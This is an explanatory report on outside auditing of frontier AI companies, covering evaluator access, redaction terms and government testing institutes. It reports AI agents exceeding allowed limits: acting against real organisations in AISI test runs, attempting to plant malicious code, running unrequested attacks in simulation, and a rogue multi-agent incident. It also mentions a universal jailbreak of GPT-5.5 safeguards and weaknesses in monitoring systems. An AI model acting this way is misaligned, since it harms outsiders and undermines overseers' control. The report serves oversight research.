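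Evaluators also need time to use what they receive. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that investigators from METR and Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises for six days after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had initially given them two days, according to Mother Jones. The agents under investigation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and the investigators acknowledged that they had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents with "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the output of these analysis agents was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

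### A desk inside the company

Evaluators who request documents have to know what to ask for. An embedded evaluator can follow up on something unexpected the day it appears and ask the system's builders why they made it that way. METR's standard for good experiments on unreleased models, quoted in Mother Jones, is access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have".

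Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and the architecture of the models. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI promised its assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", and it tailored the access to each assessment.

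Outside assessors with desks inside a company could in principle check all four claims, but only if someone is assigned to each one. OpenAI's initial assessments focus on alignment, which is whether models behave as intended, and on safeguards during training and internal use. These cover the claim about tendency and part of the claim about controls. The tasks OpenAI has described for its four assessors do not include finding out whether a spy or a dishonest employee could steal the weights.

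### When less access will do

Companies object that not every check requires deep access. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body whose members develop AI models, argues for assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose". It distinguishes three purposes: confirming the developer's own work, testing the same claim by a different method, and supplying expertise and capacity that the developer lacks. Each purpose requires different access. To repeat a developer's test, an assessor needs a nearly identical model and the exact procedure, from the prompts to the scoring rules. An assessor who reviews only the design of a test can work from documents, but will miss mistakes in how it was run.

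The Forum also says that repeating every test takes a great deal of time and computing power, and that some tests depend on trade secrets or on infrastructure that a company cannot open up securely. It suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and that independent testing should be added as models get closer to it.

Matching access to the question is sensible, and many audits would probably waste effort if they demanded full access. But under the Forum's approach, the developer decides how much access a purpose requires, based partly on its own estimate of how dangerous the model is. Outsiders should be checking that estimate. A developer that underestimates the danger will also tend to give outsiders too little access to discover the mistake. Giving outsiders deep access at the start, or a say in how much they get, would reduce this problem.

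### The four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues offer another way to decide how much access is enough with their AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They start with how confident readers need to be, then work out what evidence and how much time that requires.

| Level | Duration | Main evidence | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Typically a few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with its reasoning and with safety classifiers on or off; a few internal documents | The company's statements are largely true |
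| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months | Partial access to internals; samples of training logs; incident records, safety cases and computing records; interviews across the company | The samples are representative, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works, and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
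| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and checks of the hardware; several independent teams; unannounced inspections | Nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks, or knows an undiscovered flaw in well-studied cryptography |

The two lower levels are better at finding errors than at finding fraud. An auditor at level one might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence of a particular hacking ability. At level two, the auditor would repeat some of the company's tests, confirm that the audited model is the one in use, and check that staff followed the release procedure. At level three, the auditor would watch major training runs as they happened and could use the computing records to look for undisclosed ones. Level four is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can. Brundage and colleagues have in mind uses such as verifying an agreement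 between the United States and China.

Brundage and his co-authors called level one the peak of current practice because even the best outside assessments of 2025 were short, covered a single system or report, and relied heavily on what the company told the assessor. They count METR's review of Anthropic's pilot report among the first at this level. The group has an interest in more auditing, since Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, and several co-authors work for evaluators. But METR employees were among the co-authors, and the group still put METR's own work on the lowest level, so the rating does not flatter its contributors.

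The upper levels are out of reach partly because no usable tools for them exist yet. Level three requires a reliable account of how a company used its computing power, ideally with cryptographic proof of which training runs took place. It also requires a secure way to give outsiders white-box access to every model, but the PySyft trials covered only small ones. Level four would require inspectors to verify the physical chips, sometimes by destroying samples to look for tampering. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level three might be possible by early 2027 and level four by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, but they called both dates uncertain.

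Money is a smaller obstacle, at least for the largest companies. The paper's very uncertain estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level-one audit, $1 million or more for level two, and several million dollars a year for the levels above.

### Whether anyone has reached level two

Brundage and colleagues expected level two to become feasible by mid-2026. Companies have since made some arrangements that give deep enough access. METR's employee-level access at Anthropic appears to go beyond the samples and interviews that level two requires. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, with access to training data, selected checkpoints and monitoring systems, and with researchers to consult. This meets the standard for duration and most of the standard for evidence.

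Apollo's and METR's assessments at OpenAI are narrower than a level-two audit, which covers the company's practices as well as one or more of its systems, and draws on interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff. Apollo is looking only for subversion. METR's first assessment will study a single training run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than METR had proposed. OpenAI also selects the staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones, so Apollo's evidence may not be representative. METR's access at Anthropic comes closest to level two, but whether its work there amounts to a level-two audit will depend on what it examines and reports.

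Four levels, one for each claim, may describe these arrangements better than a single level. METR and Redwood Research's test of OpenAI's monitoring was about as short as a level-one audit, yet it provided good evidence about one control and almost none about the security of the weights. A reader who wants to know whether a system can escape and spread would learn more from the four levels than from one.

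## Evaluators invited in by the developer

METR works inside Anthropic and Apollo Research works inside OpenAI because the developers agreed to let them in. Such agreements cover publication as well as access, so even an evaluator with extensive access may be able to tell the public very little.

### How an engagement works

The developer and the evaluator first agree on a scope, which is the set of questions the evaluator will try to answer. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes a fairly open scope, in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a conclusion about a particular ability. For GPT-5, the company arranged outside tests of hacking, scheming, long stretches of independent work and the planning of laboratory experiments, among other things. Other scopes are much narrower, and some list the specific questions and the dates the answers may cover.

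The developer then provides whatever access the scope seems to require, such as models, documents, devices or interviews. The evaluator carries out the evaluation and drafts a report. Often it writes two reports, a full one for the company and a shorter one for everybody else.

The company reads the draft before publication, and its rights over the draft largely determine how independent the published version can be. If it may only comment, it can point out mistakes and ask for different wording, but the evaluator can refuse. A redaction right lets it remove confidential material, and an approval right lets it block publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

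The power to redact a report is weaker than the power to approve it, but the secrets a company redacts can also be evidence. For instance, details of how a company trained a model are commercially sensitive, but an evaluator needs them to explain why the model misbehaves. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions. METR partly addresses the problem by putting a "redaction summary statement" at the top of a report, if its contract allows, to tell readers whether the company removed anything important to the conclusions.

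### From short tests to reviews

In its early years, METR had no formal role at any company. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots and argued that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments on access. According to a caveat quoted in the post, a reliable judgement from METR's early testing of GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, would have required experiments on the final version of the model and the freedom to retrain it.

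Two years later, METR still had limited time to test o3, an OpenAI model that it reported on in April 2025. OpenAI did give its outside assessors both early checkpoints and the final candidates for release, according to the company's answers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that evaluators across the industry often get limited access, information and time, which can make their results less rigorous.

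Developers also decide whether a test happens at all. METR lists 15 reports on model evaluations since March 2023. It produced 12 of them in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose makers took no part. The list includes no models from Google, Meta or xAI.

Since October 2025 METR has also reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is low. It had published five reviews by early November 2026. METR reads Anthropic's argument along with evidence the public does not get, then publishes its view of whether the argument holds. But Anthropic writes the argument, so each review starts from the risks and evidence Anthropic chose to discuss.

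Some of the evidence is also unpublished. One section of Anthropic's February 2026 report covers the risk that AI systems take over much of AI research. It relies on internal tests of research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how the models are used inside the company, but only summarises the results. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the evaluators had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but did not review whether the company was right to leave it out. Readers therefore have to rely on two organisations' accounts of the evidence, which is better than relying on one, but they still cannot examine it themselves.

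### One report on four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI internally from 16 February to 16 March. METR did not tie the report to the release of any model, so a company could not avoid scrutiny by keeping a model unreleased.

METR tested the models, studied the internal information that the companies shared, and wrote a private report for each company. It also wrote a public report, which could include only the non-public information that the companies allowed it to disclose. A week before publication, METR sent them a draft as a courtesy, without asking for approval, and made minor edits in response to comments. METR concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not a highly robust one.

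The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which had required such approval. METR also disclosed that it had agreed to let any company leave the exercise without public notice at any point before the company approved the release of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise what they had shared, and METR noted this only when it judged a redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

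The option to leave silently is the more serious concession. The public report names four companies that stayed to the end, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth began and withdrew. A company that expected a bad result could have withdrawn without harming its reputation. If the exercise were repeated, the companies with the worst controls would have the strongest reason to drop out, and the published results would then make the industry look safer than it is.

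METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected its judgement in small ways. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so the report is little help in judging which of the four has the weakest controls. METR stands by its conclusions, and its candour about these compromises is a reason to trust it, but readers had to rely on METR to disclose them.

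### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

On 28 July 2026, the day before its researchers first arrived at OpenAI, METR set out what a thorough investigation of an incident should cover. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR thought this could take weeks or months.

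OpenAI allowed a much smaller investigation, by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) addressed seven specific questions about what the agents did and how they reasoned. Its scope excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the company's handling of the investigation, and OpenAI's planned fixes.

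Within those limits, OpenAI gave the investigators the agents' messages and about 1,300 unredacted transcripts, including the raw reasoning of individual agents. When they reported that the first set of data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more. They could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack. Readers discussing *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong pointed out that OpenAI had told the investigators its own researchers could not use the model either.

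OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private report contained more than 100 excerpts of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public report, so the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They also made changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. In their redaction statement, they say OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text.

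Critics thought the terms were far too restrictive. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms and confined the investigation to the week of the attack. This is slightly too harsh, because the agreed period began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts the investigators read date from 7 July or later. A LessWrong commenter argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and decline to invite the same people next time.

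Wijk and colleagues partly concede the second point. They write that they knew their report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and that this influenced decisions about drafting and redaction. They still stand by their findings. The published report is 91 pages long and contains a good deal that embarrasses OpenAI, so it is hard to believe the company shaped the main conclusions.

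The narrow scope matters more than the redactions. On the same day, OpenAI published its own 38-page report, which covered the full two months of the incident in less depth. The outside investigators did not see that report before publication, and confirming its claims was not part of their job. Their account covers roughly one week, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the rest. Nobody outside OpenAI has examined why its training produced agents that behaved this way, the question METR had most wanted investigators to pursue.

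### The promises of September 2026

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more permanent arrangement in an essay on 12 September. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that day that his company would do the same, and spoke of "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

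On 29 September, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which committed them to independent outside auditors. The accord brought in companies that had not made this promise before. But it is voluntary, and Tom's Guide noted that the companies kept considerable control over what outsiders could see, which risks they would investigate and what the public would learn.

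Two people told Reuters that on 5 October, less than a month after the pledges, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still negotiating for strict editorial control. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

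Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, while it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, that it redacted confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

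Companies have good reason to worry about trade secrets, because an engineer who had spent months among a company's training runs would be valuable to a competitor, whatever the contract prohibited. But a rule against working at two companies would make evaluation harder, since few people can do this work and they learn by comparing companies. Having company minders accompany evaluators would interfere less, though employees may speak less freely with a minder present.

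### Three arrangements compared

The table compares three arrangements, besides the Hugging Face investigation, that have let outsiders work inside OpenAI or Anthropic since July 2026.

| Arrangement | People | Duration | Systems | Staff contact | Redaction right | Who sets priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI (pilot) | One from each | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | Internal code and documents, for a test of the monitoring system | Some technical staff; evaluators accompanied on site | OpenAI could redact sensitive information; evaluators could not independently disclose redactions | Evaluators worked on one agreed subject, the monitoring system |
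| METR at Anthropic (announced 15 October) | Six | Continuing | Internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams; no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Narrow, predefined categories; METR may publicly dispute redactions | METR, according to Anthropic's account of its terms for established evaluators |
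| Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI (announced 16 November) | Six from Apollo | Four months for Apollo | Varies by assessment; may include checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems | For Apollo, approved staff; OpenAI must be involved before substantive talks with others | Confidential information; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions | OpenAI and each assessor agree on a focus; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |

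The pilot had the strictest publication terms. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page internal report, while the evaluators had agreed to publish only a broad summary. The evaluators found weaknesses that OpenAI says it has patched in its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. METR and Redwood Research said they expected more transparency in future.

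Secrecy is easier to defend here than in most evaluations, because a detailed public description of a weakness in a monitoring system could help someone exploit it. But this doesn't justify hiding the fact that material was redacted. Evaluators can say that a company removed something important without revealing what it was, as the Hugging Face investigators did in August. The pilot took place before the September pledges, so its terms are weak evidence that OpenAI broke those pledges. The evaluators published their summary on 22 October under the old terms.

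The four November agreements differ a good deal. Apollo and METR's main role is to reach conclusions about OpenAI's models and safeguards. Transluce is looking for gaps in the tests OpenAI uses to check whether its models behave as intended after the later stages of training. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help to monitor and debug training runs. ITPro reports that Goodfire's primary audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public should not count work done mainly for a developer as an independent check on it.

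### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The critics mainly complain that OpenAI's assessors have much less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that the scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before it dismissed him, wrote that embedded auditing requires employee-level access and cannot work if auditors are "hired to do a specific job".

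OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said assessors have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they are important to the claims being assessed.

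Ahmad's argument is a reasonable defence of a limited assessment. Apollo does not need every company document to find out whether a training run rewarded covert misbehaviour. The relevant checkpoints, training data and records may be enough for a well-founded conclusion. METR can also set its own priorities and repeat its experiments within the training run it is studying, so it has some freedom to follow up surprises.

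The reply about staff is weaker. An engineer worried about a safety problem may not want the company to know she has spoken to an evaluator. If she is not on the approved list and approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation can go very far. The right to request a meeting with her doesn't help, because the request would give her name to her employer. According to Reuters, METR had proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff, and this arrangement falls short of that.

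Internal chat is also valuable because it may record what staff noticed at the time, while they write official documents with some care for how they will look. Before the July attack, a team at OpenAI saw models reach the internet. An evaluator who could read that team's messages might have learned of the problem early, without having to know what to ask for.

Apollo's right to publish the limits of its assessment partly compensates for this. It will issue two reports, one on training incentives and the other on evaluations, internal use and whether bad reasoning would be detectable. Each will list the questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but according to Apollo's announcement, as quoted by Mowshowitz, it cannot do so simply because a finding is unfavourable.

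Under a further rule, Apollo may publish what it learns from employees only if it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was down for a weekend. If Apollo can find the outage in the logs, it can report it, subject to redaction. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the outage. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers about OpenAI's refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot report the outage.

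These rights are useful and go further than those in the summer's pilot. They allow a careful reader to discount a conclusion that depends on missing evidence. But Apollo can list only the questions it knew to ask, so the limitations will omit a problem that no document mentions, even if it would have come up in a chat channel or a private conversation.

On balance, the critics are right about the promise. Most people would not take "employee-like access" to mean access to selected systems and approved colleagues. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's earlier pledge. He finds that claim plausible because the accord requires less, and he welcomes the agreements as credible, voluntary work. The assessments could still produce good evidence about particular claims, but they will give the public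 less evidence about whether OpenAI as a whole can keep its systems under control.

### Anthropic's terms

Anthropic's agreement with METR does better on most of these points. Employees may share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages this. METR's access would presumably also include any internal chat that the risk assessment teams can read.

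The publication terms are also stronger. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content. This gives Anthropic a reason to redact sparingly, because public criticism of an unjustified redaction could harm it more than publishing the information would have.

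Even so, the three excluded categories could matter. A model's architecture, or how its parts are arranged, affects how much of its reasoning appears in text that a monitor can read. If Anthropic changed the architecture in a way that hid more of that reasoning, METR would have to notice this without seeing the architectural change. Legal privilege may be a larger gap. Companies often have lawyers direct investigations of serious incidents, which can make some of the resulting documents confidential, possibly including the records METR most wants. Nothing suggests that Anthropic has used privilege in this way, but the terms allow it.

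The team's size is another limit. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." A small team that receives as many documents as an employee does could spend most of its time reading. Krell is right if the aim is to cover the whole company, but six skilled people can still investigate a few important questions thoroughly if they choose the questions and tell readers what they left out.

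Most of Anthropic's other evaluators have far weaker rights. Reuters describes three tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Only METR is in the top tier. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after its current review.

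Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic names expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish without prior restrictions as the four conditions for a good outside evaluator. Its lowest tier does not meet the last condition. Anthropic explains that new evaluators need time to learn how its models work and to build a relationship with the company. That may justify a period in which Anthropic checks drafts for errors, but it hardly justifies a power to block publication. An evaluator's promotion to a higher tier also depends on the company it has just reviewed, which discourages candour.

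Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work fairly well, but METR is at Anthropic by invitation, while a bank cannot refuse examiners.

### What the evaluators have published so far

Since the October announcement, METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. According to METR's list of its work, the review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings came out on 20 October, and the review of the section on automated research came out on 5 November. The first came out five days after the announcement, so METR probably did much of the work under previous arrangements. Neither review is a clear test of what employee-level access can produce. A report on a risk or incident that Anthropic had not already chosen to write about would be better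 evidence.

Tom's Guide reported in October that METR was investigating the incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations. METR also lists a second risk assessment exercise, dated August to October 2026, which follows the one that covered four companies in the spring.

METR and OpenAI have preliminarily agreed on another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Apollo's four months will end in mid-March 2027 if they began with the November announcement. Apollo's reports will show publicly for the first time how OpenAI uses its right to redact when an assessor can explain how the redactions affected its conclusions.

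## Government testing institutes without powers to compel

METR and Apollo Research have inside access to a developer only as long as the developer allows it. Britain and the United States also have publicly funded institutes that test the most capable models. But these institutes have no legal power to obtain a model or stop its release, so they too depend on the developers' consent.

### Status, money and access

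Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), founded in 2023, is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models and advises ministers. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote that "current safety techniques have significant limitations", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

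The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It was first called the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

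The American centre has much less money than AISI. La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story from November 2026, calls it "tiny" and puts its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which implies that AISI gets roughly $80 million a year. In October the British government promised AISI another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimated that a level-two audit would cost $1 million or more, so the American centre could afford at most ten a year if it did nothing else.

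Both institutes get models before release because developers agree to share them. In its answers to the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, OpenAI said the American centre had tested the o3 model's hacking and biological abilities. AISI had tested o3's hacking, chemical and biological abilities, its capacity to work on its own, and an early version of its safeguards. The deepest access OpenAI gave any outside tester was to a version without filters or training to refuse harmful requests, and the longest continuous access was a little over two weeks. Results from this period fell under confidentiality agreements or needed OpenAI's approval before publication, and OpenAI mentioned no exception for governments.

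A developer that declines faces no penalty. xAI said in the same survey that it had commissioned no independent testing of its model for dangerous abilities or tendencies before release. An institute can still test such a model after release, but the developer may already have been using it internally for months.

Since June 2026, the United States has had a second voluntary route, created by Executive Order 14409 for models with advanced hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that national security agencies first measure a model against a classified standard. If the model meets it, the government asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before release to "trusted partners", the companies that get the model early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's signals intelligence agency,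 makes the final decision on whether a model qualifies.

### What the public gets to see

AISI publishes a lot, including reports on trends in what models can do, results for particular models and an unflattering account of its own mistakes in July 2026. The American centre has stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems perform, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

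The American centre still publishes advice. In October it joined the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA in issuing ten voluntary practices for dealing with agents that undermine their operators' controls during training or testing. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices include watching for unexpected activity, confirming that an incident is contained before agents resume work, and notifying the government. They draw partly on the centre's own tests of models and safeguards, so developers can learn from those tests, but the public cannot find out how any particular developer did.

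The White House has been even less open about its new testing framework. Wang (2026) reported that the administration announced the finished framework on 3 August without releasing the document, the measures it uses or a starting date (*White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News (*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

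### What a state institute adds

Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that works on civil rights and technology, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if the largest companies also run their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators. A state can do at least a few things that METR cannot easily copy.

One advantage of a government institute is that it can use secret information. Private evaluators may have to buy information about unpublished software flaws, while an intelligence agency presumably knows of some already. Staff with security clearances can also read intelligence about who is trying to steal model weights, which would help them judge whether a company's defences are good enough.

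Secret tests are harder for outsiders to correct. The Federation of American Scientists objects that, under the executive order, the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert able to catch errors. Some hacking tests may have to be classified, but that makes a second qualified reviewer more necessary.

Public money also means that an institute does not need to sell its services to the companies it tests. But the British state is not completely separate from the developers. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will give a government biosecurity programme up to £200 million in credits for using their models. Ministers announced the programme alongside AISI's extra funding.

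A state institute is also well placed to run the same test on competing companies' models and name each company in the published results. METR avoided inviting such comparisons in its report on four companies, partly to protect its relations with them. AISI published a comparison in its account of the July incident, even though the result was awkward for both Anthropic and AISI.

### The July 2026 runs

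AISI's *Incident Report* describes what began as a routine test of hacking ability. AISI wanted to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the 122 runs took a total of 19 actions that were outside the limits of the test and directed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, but the project's maintainer refused it. AISI has found no resulting harm.

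| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21 per cent of its runs and Sol in about 3 per cent. These are poor estimates of each model's usual behaviour because the runs were not independent. Later agents used things that an earlier one had left for them, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The clean record of the other five models is also weak evidence of how they usually behave. If their 44 runs were split evenly, each model had about nine, and nine clean runs are compatible with a true rate as high as 28 per cent.

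AISI's instructions were also partly at fault. OpenAI notes that the task named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going out of bounds. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

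The incident is good evidence that capable models with a hard task, an open connection and no filters will sometimes act against outsiders without being asked. Neither developer can now claim that its model never does this.

The incident gives mixed evidence about AISI's controls, rather than the developers'. No agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separated the agents from AISI's other systems, so the incident doesn't show whether it would have held. The limits on what agents could do online were too loose. General security monitoring, which was not designed to watch the test, raised the alarm on the morning of 28 July, about three days after the first unsanctioned action. Shutdown worked well, since staff stopped every run within an hour of the alarm.

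AISI admits that it once judged open internet access an acceptable risk and was too slow to revisit that judgement as models improved. It is now adding tighter network limits and live monitoring, and is checking old tests for similar behaviour. It also intends to have METR review the incident, although the two were still settling the scope when AISI published its account. A public body with AISI's expertise needed an outside check on its containment, and smaller evaluators probably need one too.

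### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in a fully simulated environment, so no real outsiders were at risk. With OpenAI's cyber classifiers off, Astra completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The reliability of that comparison depends on the number of runs, which the percentages alone do not show.

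OpenAI's own safety overview gives the opposite impression. In tests that imitated web browsing and professional computer work, OpenAI found Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take harmful actions such as circumventing controls. Both findings may be correct, since a model can behave better in office work and worse in a hacking exercise. But someone who read only the overview would have expected Astra to be safer in general. Correcting such impressions is probably the most useful thing an institute without legal powers can do.

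The simulation is also relevant to a common control, telling the model what it may not do. AISI's July instructions had been unclear, which left open whether clearer ones would solve the problem. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that AISI found Astra still acting out of scope in a minority of cases when the task's limits were explicit. A developer therefore cannot rely on instructions alone and needs limits that the model cannot ignore.

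The tests do not show whether such limits at OpenAI would work. Nobody at the company was watching the simulated network and OpenAI's classifiers were off, so the 29.2 per cent does not show how often Astra would succeed against the company's defences. It also does not show how often Astra would escape, and neither this test nor the July runs measured whether a model could copy itself, which AISI has examined separately with RepliBench.

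### The dispute over GPT-5.5

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which AISI had found to be the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. Anthropic had withheld Mythos, a model of similar ability, from the public, but OpenAI relied on safeguards to make GPT-5.5 refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users.

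AISI tested those safeguards too, and in six hours its experts found a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing them that works generally rather than for a single request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI was unable to test the final version of the safeguards properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) argued that the public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. Its author, Shakeel Hashim, objected to OpenAI being the one to decide whether it was safe, though he did not claim that GPT-5.5 was dangerous.

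Hashim complains both that AISI could not confirm the repair and that it could not veto the release. These problems have different remedies. The first could have been solved without a new law if OpenAI had promised in the testing agreement to delay the release until AISI had retested the safeguards. The lack of a veto is harder to fix. Even if AISI had found a second jailbreak the night before the launch, OpenAI could legally have gone ahead, and only a regulator with power over releases could have stopped it.

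The episode also counts in AISI's favour, because AISI found a serious weakness before the model's public release and OpenAI acted on the finding. A developer that wants to release a safe product has reason to listen to good testers. The arrangement fails when acting on a warning would be expensive, and the GPT-5.5 case doesn't show what OpenAI would have done then.

### Changes of name, leader and direction

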